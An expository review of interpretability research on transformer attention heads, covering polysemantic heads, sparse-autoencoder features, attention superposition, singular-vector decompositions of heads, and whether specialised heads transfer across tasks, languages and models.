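Work on medical coding suggests a test that would connect words to categories. *CoLa-ICD* (2026) describes a classifier that picks out a passage for each code. Removing the passage with the highest attention weight lowered the code's predicted probability by 0.097 on average. For rare codes the drop was 0.113, compared with 0.037 for a random passage. The attention weights in that model already belong to a code, whereas applying the test to shared heads would first require finding which categories each head serves.

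A researcher could start by finding a head that signals both the "father" and "director" categories when it is the only one connected. The researcher would then list the words to which the head gives the most weight in new sentences from both categories, using the rows of the attention map that feed the output layer. The next step is to set the weight on one of these words to zero, rescale the other weights, and measure how far each category's output falls. Doing the same with random words of similar weight provides a baseline.

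If removing the weight on "by" lowers the outputs for both "father" and "director" well beyond the baseline, both categories rely on that word. If removing the weight on "son" affects only "father" and removing the weight on "film" affects only "director", the categories use the same head but rely on different words. The researcher should also replace each word in the sentence while keeping the attention weights fixed. If the output falls when the weight on "film" is set to zero but not when "film" is replaced with another word, the head was using information that earlier layers had copied to that position from elsewhere in the sentence.

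## Does one head track one meaning?

A single head usually doesn't seem to track a single meaning. The most thorough survey, which covers all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, estimates that at least 90% are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated functions. But a head can look more varied than it is. For example, a head that attends to "dull" in film reviews, "undercooked" in restaurant reviews and "faulty" in product reviews might have three separate functions or one general function, such as attending to complaints. Its attention maps for these reviews would look the same in both cases.

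A head that attends to complaints in general should also attend to "noisy" in hotel reviews, while a head with three separate functions might not. This difference also affects how to interpret an ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, points out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts several functions at once. The disruption therefore shows that the model relies on the head, but doesn't identify what the head does.

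The review cites a head that Janiak and colleagues studied in 2023, in a small language model with four attention layers and no feed-forward networks. They sorted about five million rows of the head's attention maps by pattern. Most often the head attended to the last few tokens, but elsewhere it acted as an induction head, or attended from the indentation of a line of code to a deeper indentation earlier on. For each pattern, they wrote prompts with an obvious next token, then forced the head to attend only to the marker at the start of the text.

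This change cut the share of prompts where the model's top prediction was right from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation, and from 100% to 80% for attention to recent tokens. Redirecting the head's attention at other positions in the same prompts made little difference. The model therefore relied on one head for three quite different behaviors. Janiak and colleagues left many rows unclassified, so the head may have more than these three.

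### Every head in GPT-2 Small

To test a behaviour in this way, researchers first have to think of it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for candidates with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few parts chosen from a long list. For each layer of GPT-2 Small, they joined the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector z of 768 numbers. The autoencoder approximates it as

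z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and b is a constant. Each f is zero or positive and gives the strength of that feature at the current token. Training pushes nearly all the fs towards zero. In GPT-2 Small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer.

The researchers interpreted each feature by reading the texts where it was most active. One feature was active in questions, and another where "board" should come next by induction. They judged about 80% of a random sample of features interpretable. They also replaced the model's real vectors with the rebuilt ones, which kept 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, depending on the layer.

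The autoencoder describes a whole layer, so the next step is to credit its features to heads. Each direction d has 768 numbers, which divide into 12 slices of 64, one for each head. If s₁ to s₁₂ are the slices, then

share of head k = ‖sₖ‖ / (‖s₁‖ + … + ‖s₁₂‖)

If two slices have lengths of 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, their heads get shares of 0.57 and 0.43. For each head, one of the researchers then read the ten features in which that head had the largest share and judged whether they belonged together.

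| The head's ten features | Number of heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| More mixed | 118 |

The 90% estimate counts every head outside the top row, 130 of the 144. If we ignore one or two odd features, it falls to 85%.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed one case of a head with two functions without relying on the autoencoder. The head's features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. They built a set of texts for each task and removed the heads in that layer one at a time. Removing this head hurt performance most on both tasks. Testing the tasks separately partly answers the review's objection to ablation, because each result concerns a known function.

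Kissane and colleagues treat their percentage of polysemantic heads as a lower bound, since a head whose ten strongest features all match may have other roles among its weaker features. But the percentage could also be too high, because it depends on how broadly the reader defines a single role. All ten features of one head in layer 5 track the subject of the surrounding text and make related words more likely. The researchers counted this head as polysemantic because the subjects have little to do with each other, but they say it could plausibly be a general "context" head. A head that attends to complaints about films, food and products would raise the same problem.

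The features also showed that the two induction heads in layer 5 differ in how long a match they need, which their shared label hides. On random repeated sequences, one head had an induction score of 0.7 when only a single token matched. The other scored below 0.3 in that case, but above 0.7 once two or more tokens in a row matched. In real texts with a longer match, the researchers replaced a token so that only the last one still matched. The second head's score dropped from 0.55 to 0.05, while the first head still scored 0.43.

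### Years, split words and line breaks

The clearest example of a polysemantic head comes from Claude Haiku 3.5. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how this model breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to count characters. One head in an early layer attends from a line break to the previous one and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, works out the width of the line.

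Luger and colleagues looked at this head in HeadVis on a broad range of texts and found that it also does two other things. The tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends from later pieces of long words to earlier ones, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples they saw.

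Tokens that look different to a reader can still produce similar vectors inside a head. A head that joins the pieces of years and of words might be doing the same job in both cases, linking pieces that the tokeniser has separated. To check, the researchers collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where the head's output was largest. They plotted each set using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. Years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three plots.

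This is evidence against the head having a single job, but it isn't proof. Vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score, and two behaviours can overlap in a plot yet differ along directions the plot leaves out. Luger and colleagues therefore use the plots to suggest hypotheses. The plots and the attention patterns together made them fairly confident that this head is polysemantic. For future work, they propose a more direct test, in which they would build three heads that each do one of the jobs and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

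Even after the researchers had isolated the year behaviour, their description of it was slightly wrong. Attribution in HeadVis linked a feature for the token "1" to a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. There was no sign of this cut-off in the attention maps or the attributions, and the researchers don't explain it.

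### One job that looks like many

Another head in the same model seems to be the opposite case. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had found it while studying multiple-choice questions in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. In one prompt, the model has to say when the Second World War ended, choosing from 1776, 1945 and 1865. A "correct answer" feature is active at 1945, and a small group of heads attends to that option from the position where the answer is due. To test this, the researchers weakened the feature at the right option and added it to a wrong one, which changed the model's answer.

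On ordinary texts, the answer-selection head did much more than answer questions. Luger and colleagues again plotted its queries, keys and outputs, and saw one continuous cloud instead of clusters. They then ran attributions on several examples, including a multiple-choice question, a function for classifying sentiment and a conversation between two speakers. In every example, the head copied content from the token it attended to. That token had features for content the model had marked as relevant, and the token the head attended from had features indicating that the model was about to produce such content.

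The features differed each time. For example, the multiple-choice feature on the query side was never active together with the sentiment feature on the key side. The head could therefore have one general function, or many separate functions that follow the same template.

The head's weights provide some evidence for the first possibility. Suppose the model represents "correct answer" as (1, 0, 0) and "relevant sentiment word" as (0, 1, 0). These vectors are perpendicular, but if the key matrix adds the first two numbers and ignores the third, both produce a key of 1, and the head cannot distinguish between them. Luger and colleagues found something similar in the real head. The features whose keys were most like the key for "correct answer" were mostly other kinds of relevant content, although their vectors were nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" vector before the key matrix was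 applied. When they ran the same analysis on the line-width head's year behaviour, the closest features were all about years.

The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, meaning it has a single job, but they aren't fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples, and the description "relevant content" is too vague to test because it would fit almost any useful attention. With a more precise description, they could go through many texts and count the exceptions.

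If a language model used a head like this for classification, the head's attention maps could be very misleading. Earlier layers would identify the important words, and the head would only collect the result. It might attend to "dull" in a film review and "goalkeeper" in a sports report, and so seem to have a different speciality in each dataset.

Maka and colleagues raise a similar possibility for translation. Some of the heads they tested improved accuracy across different languages, kinds of problem and relations between words. They suggest that the outputs of these "general-purpose" heads share a component that is useful for several tasks. A head that helps with two tasks may therefore have only one job. Copying digits and completing web addresses seem unlikely to share a component, but Kissane and colleagues' ablation doesn't strictly rule that out.

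### One job spread over several heads

A single function can also be divided between several heads, so that none of them shows it clearly. An attentional feature is a single rule for moving information that specifies where the information comes from, where it goes and what it contains. In attention superposition, a layer has more attentional features than heads, and individual features are spread over several heads.

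A head can do several jobs without superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head's output has many dimensions, so it can write information about years in one direction and about line widths in another, and later layers can read them separately. A single feed-forward neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish between them.

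Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy experiment designed to produce attention superposition. The researchers generated five attentional features, each with its own attention weights A and OV matrix W. Feature i moves the information AᵢXWᵢ, where X contains the tokens' vectors. A model with only two heads had to reproduce the combined effect of all five features. It learned how much of each feature to put into each head, using the same proportions for the attention weights and the OV matrices.

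Let mᵢ be the two numbers that give feature i's proportions in the two heads. Multiplying everything out, the combined output of the heads, before a final step that sets negative numbers to zero, is

sum over all i and j of (mᵢ · mⱼ) AᵢXWⱼ

The model needs only the terms with i = j. In the other terms, the attention weights of one feature move the content of another, which is interference. There would be no interference if the m vectors were all perpendicular to each other. But only two directions can be perpendicular to each other in two dimensions, so the model must either drop three features or have some interference.

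The model represented the five features in superposition despite the interference, in a geometry much like the one found in earlier work on neurons that represent more features than their number would seem to allow. The interference was tolerable because the attention weights and OV matrices were sparse (mostly zeros), so the unwanted terms affected few numbers. With dense OV matrices, superposition mostly disappeared. The experiment shows that attention superposition is possible, but the researchers had built in the five features and the sparsity.

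In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a network to imitate one attention layer of an 18-layer language model. The network used 100,000 learned features, each of which could combine the attention maps of several heads. One feature tracked negative sentiment that is about to be negated, and its value changed sign once the negation had taken effect. They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

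The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They found signs that features are also spread across layers. An autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error.

A feature may also draw on several heads because those heads do the same thing. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small heads. Each small head can write in only one direction, and 64 are active for any one token. For example, one small head performs induction for the word "you". Its output comes almost equally from two of the original heads, but both are induction heads, and one could understand either without the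 other.

He and colleagues traced all the small heads back in this way. In the paper's appendix, about half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. In the main text, the figure for small heads spread over several original heads is only about 25%, so the true share is uncertain.

The method can also make one job look like many. A head that copies by induction can copy almost any word, so it has to write in many directions. If each small head can write in only one direction, the job has to be split among several. He and colleagues list separate small heads for induction on last names and on abbreviations. Luger and colleagues make this criticism of sparse autoencoders as well. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features for induction on different tokens, and a head counted as having one job only because a person recognised its features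 as related.

By May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear when several are viewed together. The line-breaking heads don't qualify because, although they work together, each is interpretable on its own.

### Splitting a head by its weights

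The methods so far need either many example texts or an additional trained network. A head's weights can also be split directly, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Applied to the product of the query and key matrices, it gives

score = λ₁(q₁·x)(k₁·y) + λ₂(q₂·x)(k₂·y) + …

Here x is the vector at the token the head attends from, y is the vector at the token it attends to, and the score is taken before scaling and softmax. Each q is paired with a k. Both are fixed directions called singular vectors, and the pair's singular value, λ, gives its strength. A pair raises the score when the dot products of x with q and y with k are both positive or both negative, so even a single pair can respond to two different combinations of words.

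*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to split the heads of Llama 3.2 1B. In a text that mentions "Halloween" and later "pumpkin", one head in layer 11 attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". According to the paper, the head copies information about the festival, so the model represents a Halloween pumpkin rather than an ordinary vegetable.

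A language model labeled each singular vector based on texts that matched it strongly. For one pair in this head, the query and key labels both described festivals and seasonal events. For another, the query label described phrases such as "from" followed by a place, while the key label covered "Inc", file extensions and abbreviations such as NY and TX.

As an invented example, suppose the holiday pair has a strength of 5 and the place pair a strength of 4. If "pumpkin" and "Halloween" match the holiday pair with dot products of 0.6 and 0.8, that pair adds 5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the score. If both match the place pair with dot products of only 0.1, that pair adds 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. Setting the holiday pair's strength to zero would remove nearly all of the score but leave the head's response to places intact, whereas removing the whole head would eliminate both. When Cho and colleagues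 zeroed the holiday pair in the real head, the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened.

The labels themselves are weaker evidence. Cho and colleagues scored each label by how well it predicted which texts would match the singular vector. The two holiday labels had F1 scores of 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.143 for random guessing. Labels for many other singular vectors scored zero, perhaps because those vectors represent something more abstract than a group of words. The researchers warn against treating high scores as proof that a direction is meaningful and rely on the ablation instead, because earlier studies obtained plausible labels even for random directions.

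It isn't obvious that singular vectors should match features, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this in a toy model where they could observe the features directly. They trained a head to attend whenever one feature was present at the first token and another at the second. The trained head had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lined up with the two features. When they used 20 pairs of features, each pair with a different strength, the singular vectors lined up with all of them.

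The researchers also proved that the match is exact for a single pair if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only slightly. The features of real models are unknown, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory, that a head's score should come from only a few singular pairs at a time. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia, which supports the theory only indirectly.

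*Beyond Components* (2025) reports that different singular directions in one head carry different functions, including one for how prominent a person or thing is and another for the start of a sequence. But these directions can fail to match the head's features, because singular vectors are always perpendicular and features need not be. And if two pairs of features are equally strong, the decomposition is not unique, so it may return two mixtures instead of the original pairs. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a singular vector may have several meanings and that a single meaning may involve several singular vectors.

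## Do specialised heads carry over to other tasks, languages and models?

Heads with a general function, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, often carry over. Heads that link particular words to a category seem to carry over less readily. "Carrying over" can mean at least four things. Suppose a head in a film-review classifier attends to "dull" and "tedious". It may have already attended to these words before fine-tuning. It may also attend to "undercooked" in restaurant reviews, or to "langweilig" ("dull") in German reviews. Or another model may contain a head that behaves the same way. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a head could work well on restaurant reviews in English and be useless in German.

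Even all four together wouldn't show that the head tracks unfavourable opinions. If it instead attends to the last adjective in a text, it could still do so after fine-tuning, in restaurant reviews and in German, and other models could easily have a similar head.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Jo and Myaeng (2020), in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, measured how much information about a task each head's output contains. They trained a simple classifier on only the head's output at [CLS] (or at the last token, in GPT models) and used the classifier's accuracy as the head's score. In two sizes of BERT, they compared the scores before and after fine-tuning on film-review sentiment, recognising paraphrases and rating sentence similarity.

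Fine-tuning raised the scores, but the heads that had scored well beforehand mostly remained the best. The heads next to them improved slightly. For sentiment, the best heads were concentrated in the top layers.

Kovaleva and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes attention maps most in the last two layers, which seems to conflict with Jo and Myaeng's result, but the two studies measured different things. A head can remain a good source of information about sentiment while attending to different words, because fine-tuning also changes the vectors at those words. Jo and Myaeng's result therefore supports the claim that heads stay useful, but it is only weak evidence that they keep the same role.

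They also joined the outputs of the best heads, 12 in BERT-base and 16 in BERT-large, and fine-tuned the model with these outputs fed into its output layer in place of the last layer's. In BERT-base, accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1% on sentiment and from 82.4% to 84.6% on paraphrases. In BERT-large, it rose from 94.0% to 94.5% on sentiment and from 84.6% to 87.7% on paraphrases. But the researchers chose the heads for each task by their scores on that task, so these gains don't show that a head good at one task helps with another.

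Their ten linguistic tests address that question more directly. Examples include identifying the tense of the main verb and detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. Heads with high average scores on the grammar tests also tended to have high scores on the meaning tests. These heads may be good at many things, or their outputs may simply contain more information about the sentence than other heads' outputs do.

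### Recognising the categories and choosing between them

The most detailed evidence on other datasets comes from language models that classify with the help of examples in the prompt. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, gave six models of 3 to 34 billion parameters eight labelled examples, followed by a new text. To answer "negative", a model has to recognise from the examples that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and not "boring". It also has to pick the right one. The researchers call these two parts task recognition and task learning. (The "learning" happens within the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights.)

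They scored every head for both parts. In a language model, each token in the vocabulary has an output vector w. The dot product of w with a head's output a, taken at the last token of the prompt, is roughly what the head adds directly to that token's score. The recognition score is the length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the category words' vectors:

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

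Here P is the projection onto that space, which removes everything at right angles to all the category words. The learning score measures how far the head favours the right category over the wrong ones, relative to that length:

learning score = average of a · (w_right − w_wrong) / ‖Pa‖

The average covers every incorrect category. In the invented example below, each vector has three numbers. "Positive" is (1, 0, 0), "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and the correct answer is "negative".

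| Head | Output a | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3, 1) | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.5, 2) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| C | (−3, −3, 1) | 4.24 | 0 |
| D | (−0.005, 0.005, 2) | 0.007 | 1.41 |

Head A raises both category words equally, while head B raises "negative" and lowers "positive". Heads C and D each show a weakness in one of the scores. Head C lowers both category words, but its recognition score is as high as A's because that score is a length, which has no sign. Head D has the same effect as B at a hundredth of the strength, yet gets the same learning score.

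Yang and colleagues ranked the heads on 50 texts from each of seven datasets, then switched off the top 3%, about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B. Without the top recognition heads, the share of answers that named one of the categories fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the top learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of valid answers fell by only about 10%, so the model usually still named a category, but more often the wrong one.

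Recognition heads attend more to the category words in the examples, while learning heads attend more to the new text. Many recognition heads are induction heads.

Across the 21 pairs of datasets, the top recognition heads overlapped much more than the top learning heads. To test transfer, the researchers identified recognition heads on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and switched them off when testing the models on the other datasets. In the three Llama models, accuracy fell almost to zero on another set of film reviews (MR) and on two datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and CB). Accuracy fell less on a dataset of question types and on a third sentence-pair dataset, SNLI. The pattern was similar but weaker in the two Qwen models. In Yi-34B, the heads mattered for SNLI rather than for MR.

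SST-2 uses the category words "positive" and "negative", while RTE uses "true" and "false", so these heads can't be specific to one pair of words. The category words also don't explain where transfer succeeds. SNLI and CB have the same prompt format and three category words, yet the Llama models lost much more accuracy on CB.

When the researchers replaced the category words in the examples with numbers, such as 0 for "negative", switching off the recognition heads they had found with the original words made little difference. If those heads work for both "positive" and "true", it isn't obvious why they wouldn't also work for "1", but other heads may handle numbers.

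A model can also score near zero while understanding the reviews, because it gets no credit for answering "boring" instead of "negative". The transfer test shows that the models need these heads to answer in the right form, but not that the heads contribute to judging films.

Yang and colleagues ran that test only with recognition heads. For learning heads, they compared two tasks combined in one prompt: naming a country's capital and giving the opposite of an adjective. About half of the top recognition heads for one task were also top heads for the other, compared with just under a third of the top learning heads. Both figures are far above chance. Over all heads, the rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.84 for recognition scores and 0.30 for learning scores. Switching off one task's learning heads hardly affected performance on the other task, while switching off one task's recognition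 heads reduced it considerably.

It makes sense that recognition should transfer more readily, because the steps are the same for any dataset. The head finds the words in the answer positions of the examples and makes them more likely, which requires no information about films. Choosing between categories depends on the content. A link from "dull" to "negative" could at best transfer to other sentiment data, and doesn't help in deciding whether a question asks for a person or a place. However, part of the contrast may come from the scoring, because weak heads like D can rank high by accident. This would reduce the overlap between datasets even if the strong learning heads were shared.

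### One circuit for two tasks

Tasks that look unrelated can require the same steps. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and should continue with "Matthew". In the other, it reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and should give the pencil's colour. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt, much as a language model does when it classifies text using categories listed in its prompt.

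To find each task's circuit, the set of components that together produce the answer, the researchers replaced heads' outputs with those from a slightly different prompt and traced the effects back from the answer. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before ("Robert" or "pencil"), and later "mover" heads attend to the possible answers and copy one of them. Between these steps, the name task uses three "inhibition" heads that make the mover heads attend less to the repeated name, while the colour task uses three other heads that pass on which object the question is about. Of the 32 heads that matter most, 25 (78%) are important for both tasks.

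GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although it always chose one of the three colours on the table. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they attended to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as one would predict from the task with names. The intervention requires knowing the answer, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model, but it is much better evidence than the overlap alone that the heads do the same job in both tasks.

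Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that a shared component need not mean a shared method, because a model may need some components for every task. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice questions, in five language models. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. When they found the circuits another way, the difference was 5.4 points.

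In Llama 3.2 3B, though, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were feed-forward networks rather than heads. The other three were an attention sink and two heads that attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. This objection applies only weakly to Merullo and colleagues' results, because they compared only heads and their intervention had the effects they predicted. It applies more directly to the transfer test with SST-2. Switching off recognition heads while the model continues a story could show whether they are specific to classification.

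Two classification tasks can also share heads only because they share answers. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), heads chosen on symbolic prompts also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. But both kinds of prompt ask for "yes" or "no", and the paper acknowledges that the heads might process the answer rather than the evidence. Two sentiment datasets that both use the categories "positive" and "negative" would raise the same problem.

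### In another language

Language models reuse many heads across languages. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied translation between eight languages, including English, Turkish, Arabic and Hindi, in Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each of the 56 translation directions, they estimated each head's contribution to the right translation by comparing a prompt containing the matching source sentence with one containing a different sentence. Some heads were among the 20 most influential in all 56 directions, and a top head that helped or hindered the right translation in one direction nearly always did the same in the others.

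For each target language, they then switched off the ten heads that most favoured the right translation. BLEU fell in all eight languages, about twice as much as when they switched off random heads from the same layers. Switching off the translation heads also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a single language. It had a smaller effect on how well they judged which of two sentences is grammatical. So these heads also contribute to tasks other than translation, but more to some than to others.

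In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) found heads that specialise in one language. They estimated how much removing each head would worsen three models' predictions of Wikipedia text in each language. They set aside the heads that ranked high in every language and switched off the top 2% of the rest. In Aya, this raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on Chinese from 8.7 to 14.1, while removing random heads raised it to 8.9. For almost every language, removing its own heads did more damage than removing another language's.

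The heads they had set aside, about 1% of the heads in Aya and 5% in Llama 3.2 3B, were important too. Removing them lowered the average score for news summaries in seven languages from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, while removing random heads made almost no difference.

The two studies are compatible because they measured heads at different positions. Brinton and colleagues measured them only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start translating, and found the most influential heads in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues counted effects at every position and found most of the important heads in the lower layers. A head that helps to read Chinese words could easily matter in Liu and colleagues' test but go undetected in Brinton and colleagues'. Setting aside the shared heads first also made the remaining ones more likely to look specialised.

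Models also differ in how much they share between languages. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) looked for retrieval heads, which attend to a fact in a long text while the model copies it into its answer. They hid the same facts in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans articles.

| Model | Retrieval heads | Active in all five languages | In two to four | In one only |
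|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 203 | 57.6% | 29.1% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 45.9% | 42.1% | 12.0% |
| Phi 3.5 | 212 | 41.5% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

Most of the single-language heads in Phi 3.5 were active only in English. Some heads in the last column may be less language-specific than they appear, because a head counts as a retrieval head only if it scores at least 0.01. A head that scored 0.011 in English and 0.009 in the other languages would count as English-only.

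Which heads specialise seems to depend more on the task than on the language. Patel and colleagues also looked for heads that attend to the matching word when the fact is in one language and the answer in another. In Qwen2.5 7B, only 2 of the 15 strongest such heads for German were also among the 15 strongest retrieval heads for German. But within each task, the heads ranked similarly across languages, with correlations typically between 0.61 and 0.95.

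The evidence in Naufil (2026), *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, is weaker. Naufil removed heads one at a time from a compressed version of Aya and reported that some affected only English, some only Hindi and some both. The tests covered only the last 12 layers. They used 500 questions per language, so a few changed answers could make a head look specialised.

None of these experiments used a text classifier. If their results apply to classifiers, a model that classifies reviews in English and German probably uses many of the same heads for both languages to choose its answer, and some different heads for each to process the words. A head that attends to "dull" could belong to either group, and only a test with German reviews would show which.

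### Counterparts in other models

Random starting weights help determine what each head does, so heads at the same position in two models, such as layer 5, head 7, may do different things. Researchers have to match heads across models by what they do. They have named several kinds that one can look for in any language model, including induction heads, retrieval heads and successor heads. Successor heads, which Gould and colleagues described in 2023, turn an item such as "Monday" into the next one in its series.

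Earlier researchers had worked out the circuit for names in GPT-2 Small, so Merullo and colleagues had to find its counterparts in GPT-2 Medium before they could compare their two tasks. They found every kind of head from that circuit, but one behaved differently. In the smaller model, the heads that lower the scores of names attend to all the names in the sentence. In the larger one, the corresponding head attends only to the repeated name, which makes it more useful because that name is the wrong answer. A description of the head based on GPT-2 Small would therefore be only nearly right for GPT-2 Medium.

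These two models belong to the same family, which probably helps. Jo and Myaeng found that high-scoring heads were in similar places in models of the same family, but in different places across families. For example, BERT models had only a few heads that were good at showing whether a sentence's subject is plural, while GPT models had more. But the largest ELECTRA model looked nothing like the two smaller ones, although all three have the same design and pre-training task.

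Yang and colleagues found recognition and learning heads in all six of their models, but this is weak evidence that the heads carry over, because any model will have a top 3% on any score. Stronger evidence is that switching off the top heads had broadly the same effects in the other models as in Llama 3 8B. Recognition heads were also in later layers than learning heads in every model. Their average layers were 26 and 17 in Llama 3 8B, and 47 and 37 in Yi-34B. But the Qwen models depended less than the others on the heads identified on SST-2 when they classified other datasets, so the same kind of head can matter more in one model than in another.

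### When a misleading cue transfers

A feature can help on new data for the wrong reason if the new data contain the same accidental pattern as the old. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic report a clear example in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they describe as preliminary work. They studied features from a sparse autoencoder, not heads, and trained a simple classifier on these features to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. A second classifier used the language model's activations directly.

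The features transferred better than the activations to unusual formats. One test set contained artificially generated prompts that were translated (into Korean and Hebrew, for instance) or encoded in base64. On this set, the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.96 with features and 0.90 with activations. In a larger model, however, the activations did slightly better on the dataset of human prompts.

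Because people can interpret the features, Bricken and colleagues could check what the classifier relied on. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit or italics for headers. These instructions have nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous, but they occurred mostly in harmless prompts, both in the artificial training data and in other artificial datasets.

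When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several of the artificial datasets but stayed about the same on the human one. Someone who had tested the feature only on artificial data might well have concluded that it tracked harmlessness.

A head that attends to the last adjective will transfer to any collection of reviews in which people finish with their verdict, whether the reviews are about films or restaurants. A more useful second dataset would test whether the head attends to the verdict or just to the last adjective. For example, its reviews could open with "A dull film" and end with a remark about the long queue. If the head still attends to "dull", the researcher can rule out a preference for the last adjective, but would still need to test other explanations, such as a preference for the first.
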